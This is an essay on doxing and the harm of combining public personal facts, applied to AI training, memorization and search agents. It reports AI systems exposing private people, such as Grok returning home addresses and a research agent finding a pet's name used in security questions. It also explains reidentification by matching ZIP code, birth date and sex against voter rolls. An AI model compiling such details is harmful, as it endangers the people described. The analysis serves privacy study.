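# Doxing as a model for the harm of combining publicly available personal information

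## What doxing is and how public information reaches AI training

Doxing is publishing someone else's personal details on the internet in an easily accessible form. The details can include a legal name, a home address, a government identity number, business records or photographs of the person's family. Sometimes they come from a security breach. In other cases they were all public already, and the doxer only looked them up, combined them and posted the result. Such cases have made doxing a model for the wider privacy claim that combining publicly available information about a person can harm them even though nobody has disclosed a secret. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied this claim to the public web pages and images that companies use to train their systems.

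The word "doxing" is hacker slang, short for "dropping documents" or "dropping dox". In *Hackers & Hatewatchers*, Theophilos (2025) traces it to the bulletin boards of the "warez" scene, a network of software pirates that emerged in the mid-1980s and had a culture of leaks and retaliation.

### Douglas's definition

Douglas's philosophical analysis, *Doxing* (2016), defines doxing as a third party deliberately making someone's personal information public on the internet. Doxers often want to humiliate, threaten or punish, but the definition doesn't require malice, so a journalist who reveals the name behind a pseudonym is also doxing. The information doesn't have to be secret either. Douglas notes that it may already be public but hard to access, or spread over so many sources that a casual searcher would never find it. Practical obscurity is the protection people have when public facts about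 them are hard to find or connect.

To describe what a doxer takes away, Douglas borrows the idea of "identity knowledge" from the sociologist Gary Marx. Marx (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, listed seven types of it:

- a legal name;
- a location or means of contact, such as an address;
- a pseudonym or code that someone can trace back to a name or place;
- a pseudonym that nobody can ordinarily trace back, such as the number that some US states gave to people taking an AIDS test, who phoned in for the result without ever giving a name;
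- a recognizable pattern of appearance or behavior, like that of the stranger who rides the same subway train at eight every morning;
- membership of a social category, such as an age group or a religion;
- a token of eligibility, such as a password, a ticket or a uniform.

A person is fully anonymous, in Marx's sense, when nobody can identify them by any of the seven.

Some types of identity knowledge reveal far more than others. Douglas notes that knowing someone is an adult man in a large European city reveals almost nothing else about him. A name can be looked up in public records and search engines. An address lets a stranger stand outside and see what the person looks like and when they come and go, so one type of identity knowledge yields two more. Douglas therefore refines his definition of doxing to mean releasing one type of identity knowledge about someone in a way that establishes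 a "verifiable connection" to another type. On this account, a telephone number is a kind of pseudonym, and tying it to a legal name is the act of doxing.

The word "verifiable" distinguishes doxing from gossip. Douglas gives the mild example of a man who wore a pink tutu to a funeral. Telling a friend about it is gossip, while releasing the photograph is doxing. Doxing also differs from defamation because it need not reveal anything discreditable, and from blackmail because it comes with no demand.

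Doxing is useful as a model because it centers on connecting pieces of information. If the wrong lay in the individual pieces, a doxer who used only public ones would have done nothing wrong. Douglas compares gathering several types of identity knowledge to building a dossier, and says the internet lets almost anyone with the time and desire do it. Bringing together separate pieces of information about one person is called aggregation, and aggregation harm is harm that comes from the combination rather than from any single piece.

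Douglas divides doxing into three types according to what the victim loses:

| Type | What the doxer reveals | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deanonymizing | the identity of someone who was anonymous or used a pseudonym | anonymity |
| Targeting | where to find the person physically, such as a home address | obscurity |
| Delegitimizing | intimate or embarrassing material meant to damage the person's standing | credibility |

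Deanonymizing, targeting and delegitimizing tend to reinforce one another. Once someone identifies a pseudonymous writer, the writer's address is easier to find. The address gives harassers the means to act, and the discrediting material gives them a supposed motive. Douglas allows that deanonymizing and delegitimizing can be justified where they expose wrongdoing that matters to the public, but he rejects targeting.

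The three types of doxing do not equally support the claim that combining public facts can cause harm. Someone can unmask a pseudonym or locate a house using only public material. Delegitimizing doxing, as Douglas defines it, releases private information, and its clearest example, posting intimate photographs without consent, simply discloses a secret. But some delegitimizing uses public material. Douglas retells an incident in which a college admissions officer read an applicant's account of wanting to escape a gang-ridden neighborhood, then found gang insignia on the applicant's MySpace page and suspected a lie. The officer consulted the researcher danah boyd, who answered that a young person in such a place might need the insignia to survive. The page became damaging when the officer compared it with the application without knowing the applicant's circumstances.

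Intention is the hardest part of the definition to apply to AI. Under Douglas's definition, exposing someone by accident is not doxing. Anderson and Wood (2021), in *Doxxing*, reviewed 32 academic articles on the subject and used a broader definition. They built on Douglas's three types but added unintentional doxing, which results from carelessness or negligence, as when a journalist fails to protect a source.

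### From a web page to a model

Personal details usually reach an AI system without anyone taking an interest in the person they describe. The process begins with scraping, the automated copying of web pages by programs called crawlers or bots. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article by Solove and Hartzog (2025), argues that scraping differs from looking things up by hand because it cuts the cost of obtaining and keeping information at scale. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away with a small text file named robots.txt. Many bots comply, but the file has no legal or technical force of its own.

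*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how personal information reaches AI training through DataComp CommonPool, a large public collection of images with captions. First, someone uploads personal information to a website, and the person it describes may not know. A web archive then copies the site along with many others. CommonPool drew on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes repeated snapshots of the web. Its curators extracted image addresses and the attached text from snapshots dated 2014 to 2022, and managed to download 16.8 billion samples. After filtering out unwanted content and removing duplicates, they published the remaining 12.8 billion as a table of links. Each user of the dataset downloads the samples afresh from those links and can then train models on them. Many sites began turning AI crawlers away only in 2023, after these snapshots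 had been taken.

Commercial developers draw on similar sources and others. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports training data of more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl, licensed and user-provided material, and the company's own crawler, which may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* likewise lists public pages, forums, blogs and posts. OpenAI says it filters out sites that aggregate personal information. When such a filter works, it removes ready-made dossiers but leaves the scattered facts in the training data.

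Training uses this text to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer has the model predict the next word in a passage. In OpenAI's example, the passage is "Instead of turning left, she turned", and early predictions are close to random. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right word more probable. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a system that can write, summarize and answer questions. The finished model consists of a very large set of parameters rather than a collection of stored pages, and OpenAI accordingly states that its models do not keep copies of their training data.

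That accurately describes what the developer stores, but if training has made one particular continuation overwhelmingly probable, the model will still produce the original passage word for word, even though no copy of it exists. This is called memorization. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured it on 483 pieces of personal information of the kind found in training text: email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They gave each model the words that came before the item in the original document and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. Pythia-6.9b, an openly available research model with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 percent of the items exactly. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 percent.

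The rate does not apply directly to commercial products. OpenAI removes duplicate passages from its training data, partly to keep its models from repeating them, and trains the models to decline requests for private information. The test also supplied the exact surrounding text, which a stranger looking someone up would rarely have. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may give out personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet.

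A model that answers from its parameters can use only what it retained from training, which may be out of date, imprecise, or absent for a person who isn't prominent. With a search tool, the model writes a query, receives the text of live web pages, and answers from that text, without any change to its parameters. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, can repeat this process, for example by finding a person's employer on one page, using the employer's name to find a staff list, and using the staff list to find the person's town. A single mention on an obscure page is enough, because the model doesn't need to have retained it from training.

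In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report asking ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches the web at length before answering, about a particular individual. It found the name of the person's cat in a comment embedded in the code of a web page. Websites use such details in security questions for people who have lost a password. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented this, since the fact came from the live web. The same applies to a test of Grok, xAI's chatbot, by the technology outlet Futurism. According to EPIC, an American privacy organization, Grok reportedly returned correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures, and it attributed some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data.

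Mireshghallah and Li classify these cases by the model's role. The model acts as a data store when it repeats training text and as a search engine when it gathers exact facts from the web. It acts as an inference engine when it derives something that none of its source material states, such as a person's age or location from innocuous remarks. A model can combine inference with either of the other roles.

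### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the reasoning from doxing to a general claim about public information runs as follows.

1. Each of several facts about a person is public, but finding the facts or connecting them with one another is costly.
2. Combining them in an accessible form lowers that cost, or reveals something that no single fact revealed.
3. The lower cost, or the new revelation, sets back the person's interests, for instance in physical safety, in keeping a job or in deciding who knows what about them.
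4. The person did not agree to the combination by exposing the facts one by one.
5. Therefore a compilation can harm someone, and give them grounds for complaint, although it discloses nothing secret.

Reaching AI takes one more step:

6. Training a model on public data, or operating the system that training produces, does the same thing to the people in the data as a compilation does.

Few people dispute that public facts can be hard to find, or that combining them changes what a stranger can do with them. How much it changes in a given case is an empirical question. If a data broker already sells a person's address alongside their name, another compilation may save a stranger very little effort.

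The claim about interests is the first that people seriously dispute. A stalker who uses a compiled address has plainly harmed someone. It is less clear whether the compiler has harmed anyone before somebody acts on the information, or has only created a risk, and whether losing obscurity is itself a harm.

Consent is even more contested. Some argue that people who publish facts about themselves have waived any claim over what others do with those facts. Whether someone is harmed does not depend on this point, since people can suffer from something they agreed to, but whether they have grounds for complaint does. Orrù surveys the dispute in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* and finds that supporters and opponents of reuse appeal to the same ethical and legal standards. Some hold that only fresh consent makes a new use legitimate. Others distinguish the data a person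 made public from the information somebody can extract from it, or look to the norms of the setting in which the person first shared it, an approach known as contextual integrity. The waiver argument also does not apply to facts that a third party posted.

Extending the comparison with doxing to AI is the most disputed step, partly because people mean different things by it. Some mean that scrapers gather scattered information at very low cost. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey by Weidinger and colleagues, claims instead that a model that discloses private information in its outputs can have the same effects as doxing, including psychological and material harm. Mireshghallah and Li worry about aggregation by systems that search. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A training set of a billion pages may contain every fact about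 a person without putting any two of them together, and OpenAI maintains that it uses such data to develop a model's abilities, not to build profiles of individuals. Training also falls outside Douglas's definition because the developer does not intentionally release information about a particular individual to the public, so the comparison has to rest on what happens to the person described.

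## Why combining public facts can harm the person they describe

Compiling public facts about a person can harm them in three ways. It may make the facts easier to find, identify someone whom no single fact identifies, or reveal something not contained in any one of them. Every fact was already public, but compiling changes something different in each case, and the argument for calling the change harmful differs too.

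### Lower cost

Before governments computerized their records, anyone could read a court file or a driver's record, but they had to travel to the office that held it and copy out what they needed. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) points out that this effort gave the people in the records "de facto protection". In *The Digital Person*, Solove compares looking someone up then to a scavenger hunt through local offices. The US Supreme Court recognized this practical obscurity in a 1989 case about criminal records.

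Several legal scholars have written that the internet put an end to it. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, reply that people online depend on obscurity all the time, though distance and filing cabinets no longer produce it. On their definition, information is obscure online if its context lacks one or more of four things that people need in order to find or understand it:

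- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can turn it up;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something ties it to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can tell what it is about.

Obscurity comes in degrees. A blog that only invited readers can open, and that search engines don't list, is close to completely obscure. A Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph is easy to find, but only some readers can tell whose it is. Hartzog and Stutzman complain that US courts have usually ignored these differences and treated anything online that anyone could reach as public. A doxing post can remove all four kinds of obscurity at once, since it puts the facts on an open, searchable page, names the person and explains what the facts mean.

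A hypothetical example shows why the time needed to find information matters. Suppose 10,000 strangers are hostile to a woman who has said something unpopular, and her address is public but takes a day to find. If 1 percent of them would spend the day, 100 people get the address. One of them then posts it beside her name, where anyone can find it in a minute. If 20 percent of the strangers would act on a page like that, the number able to act rises from 100 to 2,000. The address was lawfully available all along, but after the post nobody else has to spend a day searching for it.

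The post makes little difference to the original 100, who would have found the house anyway, so the danger comes from the other 1,900. An essay from Stanford CIS (2013), a research center at Stanford Law School, similarly argues that the effort of searching deters less committed people, although determined searchers with the right tools can always get the information.

A compilation adds less danger when the information was already easy to find. Sharma, Kadri and Adler, in *Brokering Safety*, describe data brokers who let an abuser locate a victim with one search and a few dollars. If 15 percent of the strangers in the example would have paid for such a search anyway, the post raises the number able to act only from 1,500 to 2,000, rather than twentyfold.

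Jane Kirtley, a legal scholar quoted by Hartzog and Stutzman, holds that turning a paper record into an electronic one should not alter its "inherently public nature". She may be right about the record's legal status, but the change still affects how many people can act on it. Other critics of obscurity defend the rule that there is no privacy in public, arguing that the benefits of openness, such as exposing official misconduct, outweigh the loss of obscurity. They accept that people lose something and dispute only whether the loss is worth it.

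### Identification

Millions of people share a sex, and thousands share a postal area or an exact date of birth. None of these facts identifies anyone by itself, but each rules out many of the people who fit the others, so a few together can single out one person. The table shows this for a country the size of the United States, with 340 million people in about 33,000 postal areas and birth dates spread over 80 years.

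| What a stranger knows about someone | Other people who fit, on average |
|---|---|
| Lives in the country | 340 million |
| Also the postal area | 10,300 |
| Also the sex | 5,150 |
| Also the year of birth | 64 |
| Also the day and month of birth | 0.18 |

The last figure assumes that 10,300 people are spread at random across the 58,400 possible combinations of two sexes, 80 birth years and 365 birthdays. Each person then shares a combination with an average of 0.18 others, so the chance of sharing it with no one is about e^(−0.18), or 84 percent.

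This calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over postal areas, sexes and birth dates. In reality some areas have far more residents than others, which lowers the result because most people live in the populous ones. For example, if two areas each had 10,000 residents, 84 percent of them would be unique. If one area had 1,000 residents and the other 19,000, 95 percent of them would live in the larger area, where only about 72 percent would be unique, and the figure for the two areas together would be 74 percent. A reader commenting on a blog post by Cook did the calculation with 25,000 people per postal area and got about 64 percent.

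Golle (2006) reached a similar result in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, using 2000 census counts of males and females of each age in 33,233 postal areas. The counts did not include exact birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. He estimated that the combination of sex, ZIP code (the US postal code) and full date of birth was unique for 63 percent of the population in 2000 and 61 percent in 1990. With only the month and year of birth instead of the full date, the share in 2000 fell to 4.2 percent, and with only the year it fell to 0.2 percent.

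Sweeney's earlier and much more famous estimate was higher. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) found that the same three facts were likely to make 87 percent of Americans unique in 1990, or 216 million of 248 million people. Golle could not explain the gap, for lack of detail about how Sweeney had collected and analyzed the data, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it. Sweeney sorted the residents of each ZIP code into eight age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date, which is 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. If a group had no more people than combinations, Sweeney counted everyone in it as likely to be unique, and if it had more, Sweeney counted no one in it.

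The rule counts too many people in smaller groups as unique, because people aren't spread evenly across the combinations. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40 percent will have one to themselves. The rule also misses some people in larger groups who are unique. Golle's figure is the better estimate of how many people the three facts single out.

Putting a name to a unique set of facts requires a second list that contains both. Sweeney bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital records that circulated without names often contained ZIP code, birth date and sex too, so anyone who had both files could match them and link a diagnosis to a named person.

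Sweeney's team later tested the whole procedure on real people. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that the team reviewed the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in a DNA research project, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of those 579, or 42 percent. The project confirmed that 97 percent of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. The success rate was below 63 percent, presumably because the records available to a searcher don't include everyone.

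The same reasoning applies to a pseudonymous writer who might thank readers for birthday wishes in one post, give their age in another and complain about the local post office in a third. Each post may have seemed safe because it didn't identify the writer on its own. Together they could, depending on how many people nearby fit the same details. Golle found 3,744 other 19-year-old women in one ZIP code of College Station, Texas, a university town, so even an exact birthday would leave about ten women there who fit. People over 50 are much easier to single out.

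### New knowledge

Easier access and identification both concern facts that somebody has already recorded, but a compiler can also learn things that nobody has recorded. Nissenbaum imagines a man out in public on April 4, 1997. One person notices that he is tall and blond and is wearing chinos and a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buy three cases of wine. A third overhears him discussing his son's progress with a schoolteacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of the four learns much, but somebody who had all four observations could begin to describe his family, habits and politics.

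Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, treats aggregation as a privacy problem in its own right. An observer learns little from one piece of information, but when combined, "bits and pieces of data begin to form a portrait of a person" (Solove, quoted in Open Rights Group, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*). The taxonomy lists aggregation separately from identification and increased accessibility, a useful distinction because one can occur without the others. A shop can build a detailed portrait of a customer it knows only by a card number, and a website can make an address easier to find without adding any information to it.

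Nissenbaum gives two reasons why people are right to object to aggregation. The first is that the compiler almost always moves information from a setting where it was appropriate to one where it isn't. The second, which Nissenbaum considers closer to the core of the problem, is that while isolated bits of information reveal little, assemblages "are capable of exposing people quite profoundly".

Combining public facts exposes a person largely through what others can infer from them. A compiler who knows that someone has bought a home pregnancy test can guess at her recent activities, and one who knows that someone owns a house in affluent Palo Alto can put a lower limit on their wealth. Nissenbaum also quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman on how a collection of public facts can show who a person's friends are and what she does for fun, and from there whether she is punctual or faithful. Such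 conclusions are probable at best. The customer may have bought the test for her sister, and the college applicant whose MySpace page displayed gang insignia may have needed them to stay safe. Someone can lose a job or a marriage over a false conclusion as easily as over a true one.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity aims to explain what makes a setting appropriate for a piece of information. People have expectations about what information suits which relationship. Patients tell doctors about their symptoms, and borrowers tell banks about their income, without feeling that this invades their privacy. An employer may ask about past jobs but not about sexual orientation. Breaking such norms violates contextual integrity, even if the information isn't intimate. Nissenbaum's examples include the annoyance people felt when clerks at the Radio Shack electronics chain asked customers paying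 cash for their name and address.

A fact that is public in one setting is therefore not always acceptable to use in another. Nissenbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, in which a woman is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but private about her sexuality with her family and coworkers in Sacramento. Anyone on San Francisco's public streets may see her march, but she may still have grounds to complain if somebody confronts her about it in Sacramento. Whether she waives her privacy by appearing in public is a separate dispute.

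An obvious weakness of contextual integrity is that norms change. If it protects only current customs, the objection to compiling personal information will lapse once people get used to it. Nissenbaum recognized this problem in 1998 and answered that at least some of the norms must protect something of independent value. She drew on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people decide how close their relationships are partly by choosing what to tell whom. But she admitted that she had no ready theory of contexts and their norms.

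Nissenbaum's later formulation, as Hartzog and Stutzman summarize it from her work of 2004 and 2010, goes further by holding that norms of information flow govern every area of life, so no information is open to every use. A context is a structured social setting, such as education, health care or politics, that has developed over time. Its norms sustain its activities and relationships, protect people from harm and balance the distribution of power. A critic can therefore test a new practice against these purposes as well as against custom. If patients expected doctors to publish what they were told, many would stop being frank, and medicine would suffer even if everyone had become used to the practice.

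Contextual integrity explains why a fact being public doesn't settle whether someone may pass it on. But it does not by itself establish that combining facts can cause harm when the separate facts do not, because passing on a single fact can violate it. Someone who tells the marcher's family in Sacramento about the march does so without combining anything. The argument for aggregation harm in the strict sense rests on what the combination exposes.

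### Harm with and without a hostile reader

Some of these harms occur only if somebody acts on the compilation, as when a stalker goes to the person's house or a harasser calls them. Whoever acts may bear no ill will. In *The Digital Person*, Solove describes lenders and employers who consult such files when deciding on a loan or a job. The person described may lose the loan without ever learning that the file existed.

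A compiled record can lead people to censor themselves even if nobody reads it. Nissenbaum quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which neighbors write down everything they see from their windows and then pool their notes into profiles of everyone who passes. Looking out of a window is harmless, but Hunter thought that the pooled record, even if nobody ever used it, "would certainly change the way we act in public". A passerby might still buy wine but stay away from a political march. People have to know or suspect that the record exists for it to change their behavior, so a false rumor of a record would have this effect, while a secret record would not.

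A person can lose control over their information even if nobody reads the profile compiled about them and they never suspect it exists. If Rachels is right that people shape their relationships by choosing what to disclose, then a person loses part of that choice when a stranger holds their profile. This is the broadest claim about the harm of aggregation and the hardest to establish, since the person's life may go on exactly as before.

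Many people would say that the compilation itself does no harm, and that only the stalker who misuses it does. Calo (2010), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, offers a careful account that goes part of the way with them. Calo recognizes two main categories of privacy harm:

- subjective harm is the unwanted perception of observation, with the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that it brings;
- objective harm is the unanticipated or forced use of information about a person against that person.

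Calo compares subjective and objective privacy harms to assault and battery in law, where assault is the anticipation of a blow and battery is the blow itself. A mere risk of misuse falls into neither category. On this account, a dossier that nobody has used causes no privacy harm while the person it describes doesn't know it exists. It does cause harm if the person finds out and is frightened, even if no stalker ever comes.

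Leaving risk out keeps the concept clear, but the compiler may still have done something wrong. Suppose, with another invented number, that each stranger able to act on the woman's address has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming to her house within the year. With 100 such strangers, the chance that at least one comes is about 1 percent, and with 2,000 it is about 18 percent. Whoever posted the address has exposed her to that increase in risk, just as a drunk driver endangers other people on the road even when nobody gets hurt.

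She may also have to change her locks or move before anyone acts on the information. Sharma, Kadri and Adler write about victims of abuse who have already changed their names and moved because their safety depends on hiding. Someone who publishes their new details destroys the protection they gained by moving, and they may have to move again whether or not the abuser ever looks. The objection is therefore strongest against a compilation that nobody reads, knows about or is likely to use. Doxing is nearly the opposite, because the doxer publishes the compilation and often wants people to act on it.

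### Whether "privacy harm" is too loose a category

Calo's narrow definition was partly a response to Solove, whose taxonomy lists many kinds of privacy problem without saying what they have in common. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), Angel and Calo argue that scholars who follow the taxonomy count something as a privacy problem if recognized authorities, such as courts and established academics, already talk about it as one. The field therefore covers a police drone at an apartment window, a higher price for test preparation in an Asian American neighborhood and farm robots with cameras, but not a fake news headline on TikTok, and nobody can explain why. Angel and Calo fear that such a broad idea of privacy hides the value at stake, which in the pricing case is equality, and makes it easier for a skeptical court to dismiss a serious harm as only a matter of privacy.

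Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that it is a mistake to demand a single definition of privacy. He follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noted that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like members of a family. For Solove, "privacy" is likewise an umbrella term for related problems, which people should examine one at a time. He considers narrow definitions the greater danger, because judges and legislators who adopt one overlook harms that don't fit it. For example, a court that believes only secrets can be private has no reason to examine the aggregation of public facts.

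This dispute matters little for most of the harms in this section. A woman whose attacker found her through a compiled address has suffered a harm to her safety, and a man who stays away from a march has lost some of his freedom to take part in politics. Both could state their complaint without the word "privacy", and following Angel and Calo's advice to name the value at stake would make it clearer. The dispute matters more for loss of control, because someone whose profile sits unread in a stranger's file can't point to an injury, a lost job or a change in their behavior. Whether they have been harmed depends on whether control over information about oneself is worth having for its own sake.

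## Whether people keep a claim over facts they have made public

People can suffer harm without anyone wronging them. A bookseller may lose her living when her customers all move to a better shop across the road, but that shop hasn't violated her rights. A defender of compiling public facts can similarly argue that the person described may end up worse off, but the compiler took nothing she still had a claim to. Whether this is right depends on what people give up when a fact about them becomes public.

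### Reasons to think they keep no claim

One way to deny that people keep a claim over public facts is to define privacy so that it excludes them. Lee's *W. A. Parent on Privacy* quotes the philosopher William Parent's definition, on which people have privacy to the extent that others lack "undocumented personal knowledge" about them. Parent counts a fact as personal if most people in a society reveal it only to close friends, or if a particular individual is acutely sensitive about it. He counts it as documented if it appears in a newspaper, a court proceeding or another official document open to the public. Parent accepts that such documents can contain very personal information, such as an arrest many years ago for homosexual activity, but he still excludes that information from what privacy covers. On this view, a reader who happens on a name in an old newspaper story has not invaded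 anyone's privacy.

Parent's definition of privacy still covers facts that someone infers from public documents, as long as no document states them. If a compiler works out from hotel bills in one court file and a travel schedule in another that a man was having an affair, that knowledge is undocumented and the man has lost privacy. The definition rules out only the complaint that somebody made a documented fact easier to find.

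Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in a 1975 essay, reprinted as *The right to privacy* (2009), that the right to privacy consists of other rights that people have over their property and their own bodies. Thomson opens the essay by remarking that nobody seems to have "any very clear idea what" the right to privacy is. *The right to privacy unveiled* calls Thomson's position reductionism, and reports that the great majority of philosophers and legal theorists who have considered the matter accept a moral right to privacy but disagree about its nature.

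Thomson held that people can give up these rights, even by carelessness. Suppose you own a picture and have a right that others not look at it. Thomson thought you intentionally waive that right if you invite someone to look, make them look, or let them look. In her view, you also waive it, unintentionally, if you want nobody to see the picture but leave it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble not to look, or where nobody could be expected to know that it belonged to anyone. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same logic seems to cover whatever a viewer can infer from the picture. If it shows you at high school, a viewer may be able to tell which school it was and how happy you were there.

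But someone who waives the right not to be looked at may still keep other rights. According to Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, a set of course notes, Thomson recognized two kinds of rights concerning information: that others not take certain steps to find out facts, and that they not use those facts in certain ways. A doxer who reads an address in a public register has taken no forbidden step, but the picture examples don't show whether posting it is a forbidden use.

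### The "knock-down" argument

Nissenbaum called one objection to privacy in public the normative "knock-down" argument because it was so common and so rarely challenged. According to this argument, the information is usually trivial, so other interests easily outweigh a person's interest in it. Someone who walks downtown in a red sweater has also shown it to everyone and can't reasonably expect to take that information back. The argument's strongest point is that letting the walker keep a claim over the sweater's color would restrict other people's freedom, since everyone else on the street would have to look away or at least keep quiet about what they saw.

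Companies and courts have both relied on the argument that people give up their claim over facts they have made public. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with information on about 120 million Americans, including their addresses, household incomes and likely purchases. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies canceled the product in January 1991. Executives insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because they had planned to use only information from the public domain. In a 1992 case, US tax agents had reassembled documents that a man had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide and put out with his garbage. The court compared him to someone who holds a private conversation in public and accepts the risk that others will overhear. The agents could not have learned much from any single strip, so the court in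 effect held that he had accepted the risk of somebody combining them.

Nissenbaum replies that the argument equivocates between exposing something for observation and yielding control over it. A supermarket shopper lets other shoppers see what is in her cart, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let somebody record the contents, sell the record, and combine it with others to model and manipulate her behavior. Copyright law already recognizes this difference by letting an author show every word of a book to the public and still control who copies it.

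The reply defeats the claim that people have given the information away, but it doesn't show that a compiler needed their consent. A defender of compilation can say that it is no different from remembering a stranger's sweater, which we may do without asking. The answer then depends on how much a restriction would burden other people. A duty not to look at others would make it impossible to walk down a street. A duty not to sell files on strangers would change little for most people, though it would burden some who have good reasons to compile, such as biographers, investigative journalists and tenants checking on a landlord. The knock-down argument therefore succeeds against a right never to be seen, but compilation requires weighing the interests of both sides, and Nissenbaum holds that the balance no longer obviously favors the observer.

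### Waiver and unforeseen inferences

If consent to one thing is not consent to another, we need some way to tell what a person has consented to. Rumbold and Wilson approach this through an app called Samaritans Radar, launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline. The app alerted Twitter users who signed up whenever it detected signs of distress or suicidal thoughts in the public tweets of someone they followed. It monitored people without notifying them or asking for their consent. In its answers to common questions, the charity said that user privacy was "not an issue" because all the data was public. A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and Samaritans withdrew the app for good nine days after the launch.

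Rumbold and Wilson argue that the charity was wrong to treat a public tweet as a waiver, because people can waive a right only on purpose. Somebody who absentmindedly leaves the keys in a car hasn't given the car away. If someone carelessly leaves a picture where a visitor can't help seeing it, the visitor can't have a duty not to see it. Rumbold and Wilson call such a duty "defunct". But the visitor can still refrain from describing the picture to others, so that duty remains. Similarly, someone who receives a salacious email meant for another person shouldn't read it, let alone forward it.

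Inference complicates this, because people often publish one fact without realizing that it reveals another. Rumbold and Wilson make the right to privacy follow what the person meant to make public, with these results:

| Information about a person | Does her right to privacy still cover it? |
|---|---|
| She has kept it private | Yes |
| It was always public | No |
| She made it public on purpose | No |
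| She made it public by accident | Yes |
| Someone can infer it from a fact she published on purpose, and she meant to reveal both | No |
| Someone can infer it from a fact she published on purpose, but she did not mean to reveal it | Yes |
| Someone can infer it from a fact she published by accident | Yes |

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her own genetic code online under her name, unaware that a specialist could deduce the disorder from it. A researcher named Brian does so and tells the newspapers. Thomson's view seems to imply that he has violated none of her rights. Rumbold and Wilson think he has, because she meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis.

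They accept the awkward consequence that if Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduced her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right merely by making the effort to work it out, even if he told nobody. They qualify this in three ways. The duty not to draw inferences doesn't apply to those people can't help drawing. Judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, are not private information. And infringing a right can be justified overall, as when a man works out that his sister has lost her job and tells the family so that they can support her.

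Rumbold and Wilson also limit the duty to information that one has reason to think was once private and that the person would have wanted to keep private, so Brian may publish Annabel's eye color. Researchers may search tweets for signs of flu, since flu carries no stigma and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms, but most people would regard suicidal thoughts as private.

The example closest to doxing is Creepy, a program that took a Twitter or Flickr username and downloaded the person's posts and photographs. Smartphones often store the location in a photograph's file without the user knowing, and Creepy plotted these locations on a map. One tweet's location might reveal little, but the whole map showed clusters around the person's home, workplace and other places they often went. Rumbold and Wilson find it intuitive that using Creepy to map someone's movements would wrong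 that person.

Their theory also protects a pseudonymous writer whose name somebody works out by combining posts, because the writer never meant to reveal it. It does much less for a woman who deliberately published her address and her workplace and objects only that a doxer has made them easy to find together, because she has waived her claim over both. Her expectation that few people would look makes no difference, since Rumbold and Wilson count a fact as public once a person discloses it to anyone not bound to keep it confidential. The theory is unclear about facts that the state publishes. A homeowner who appears in a property register because the law requires it has not waived anything, but Rumbold and Wilson also deny any claim over information that was never private. Their example of such information is the color of the sky, which doesn't settle whether an address in a public register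 also counts.

### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends almost the opposite rule, the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, and concludes that Smith does. Smith didn't know that this followed and didn't want Tom to know it. Mainz finds it plausible that Tom has done nothing wrong, since he obtained both premises legitimately and only applied a rule of logic.

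In the second example, the inference comes from a computer instead of a doctor. Jones likes to tell his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a machine-learning model on publicly available data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, a correlation that exists in the United States. The computer then calculates that Jones very probably votes Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics from Tim and did not know that his truck revealed them, but Mainz holds that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy.

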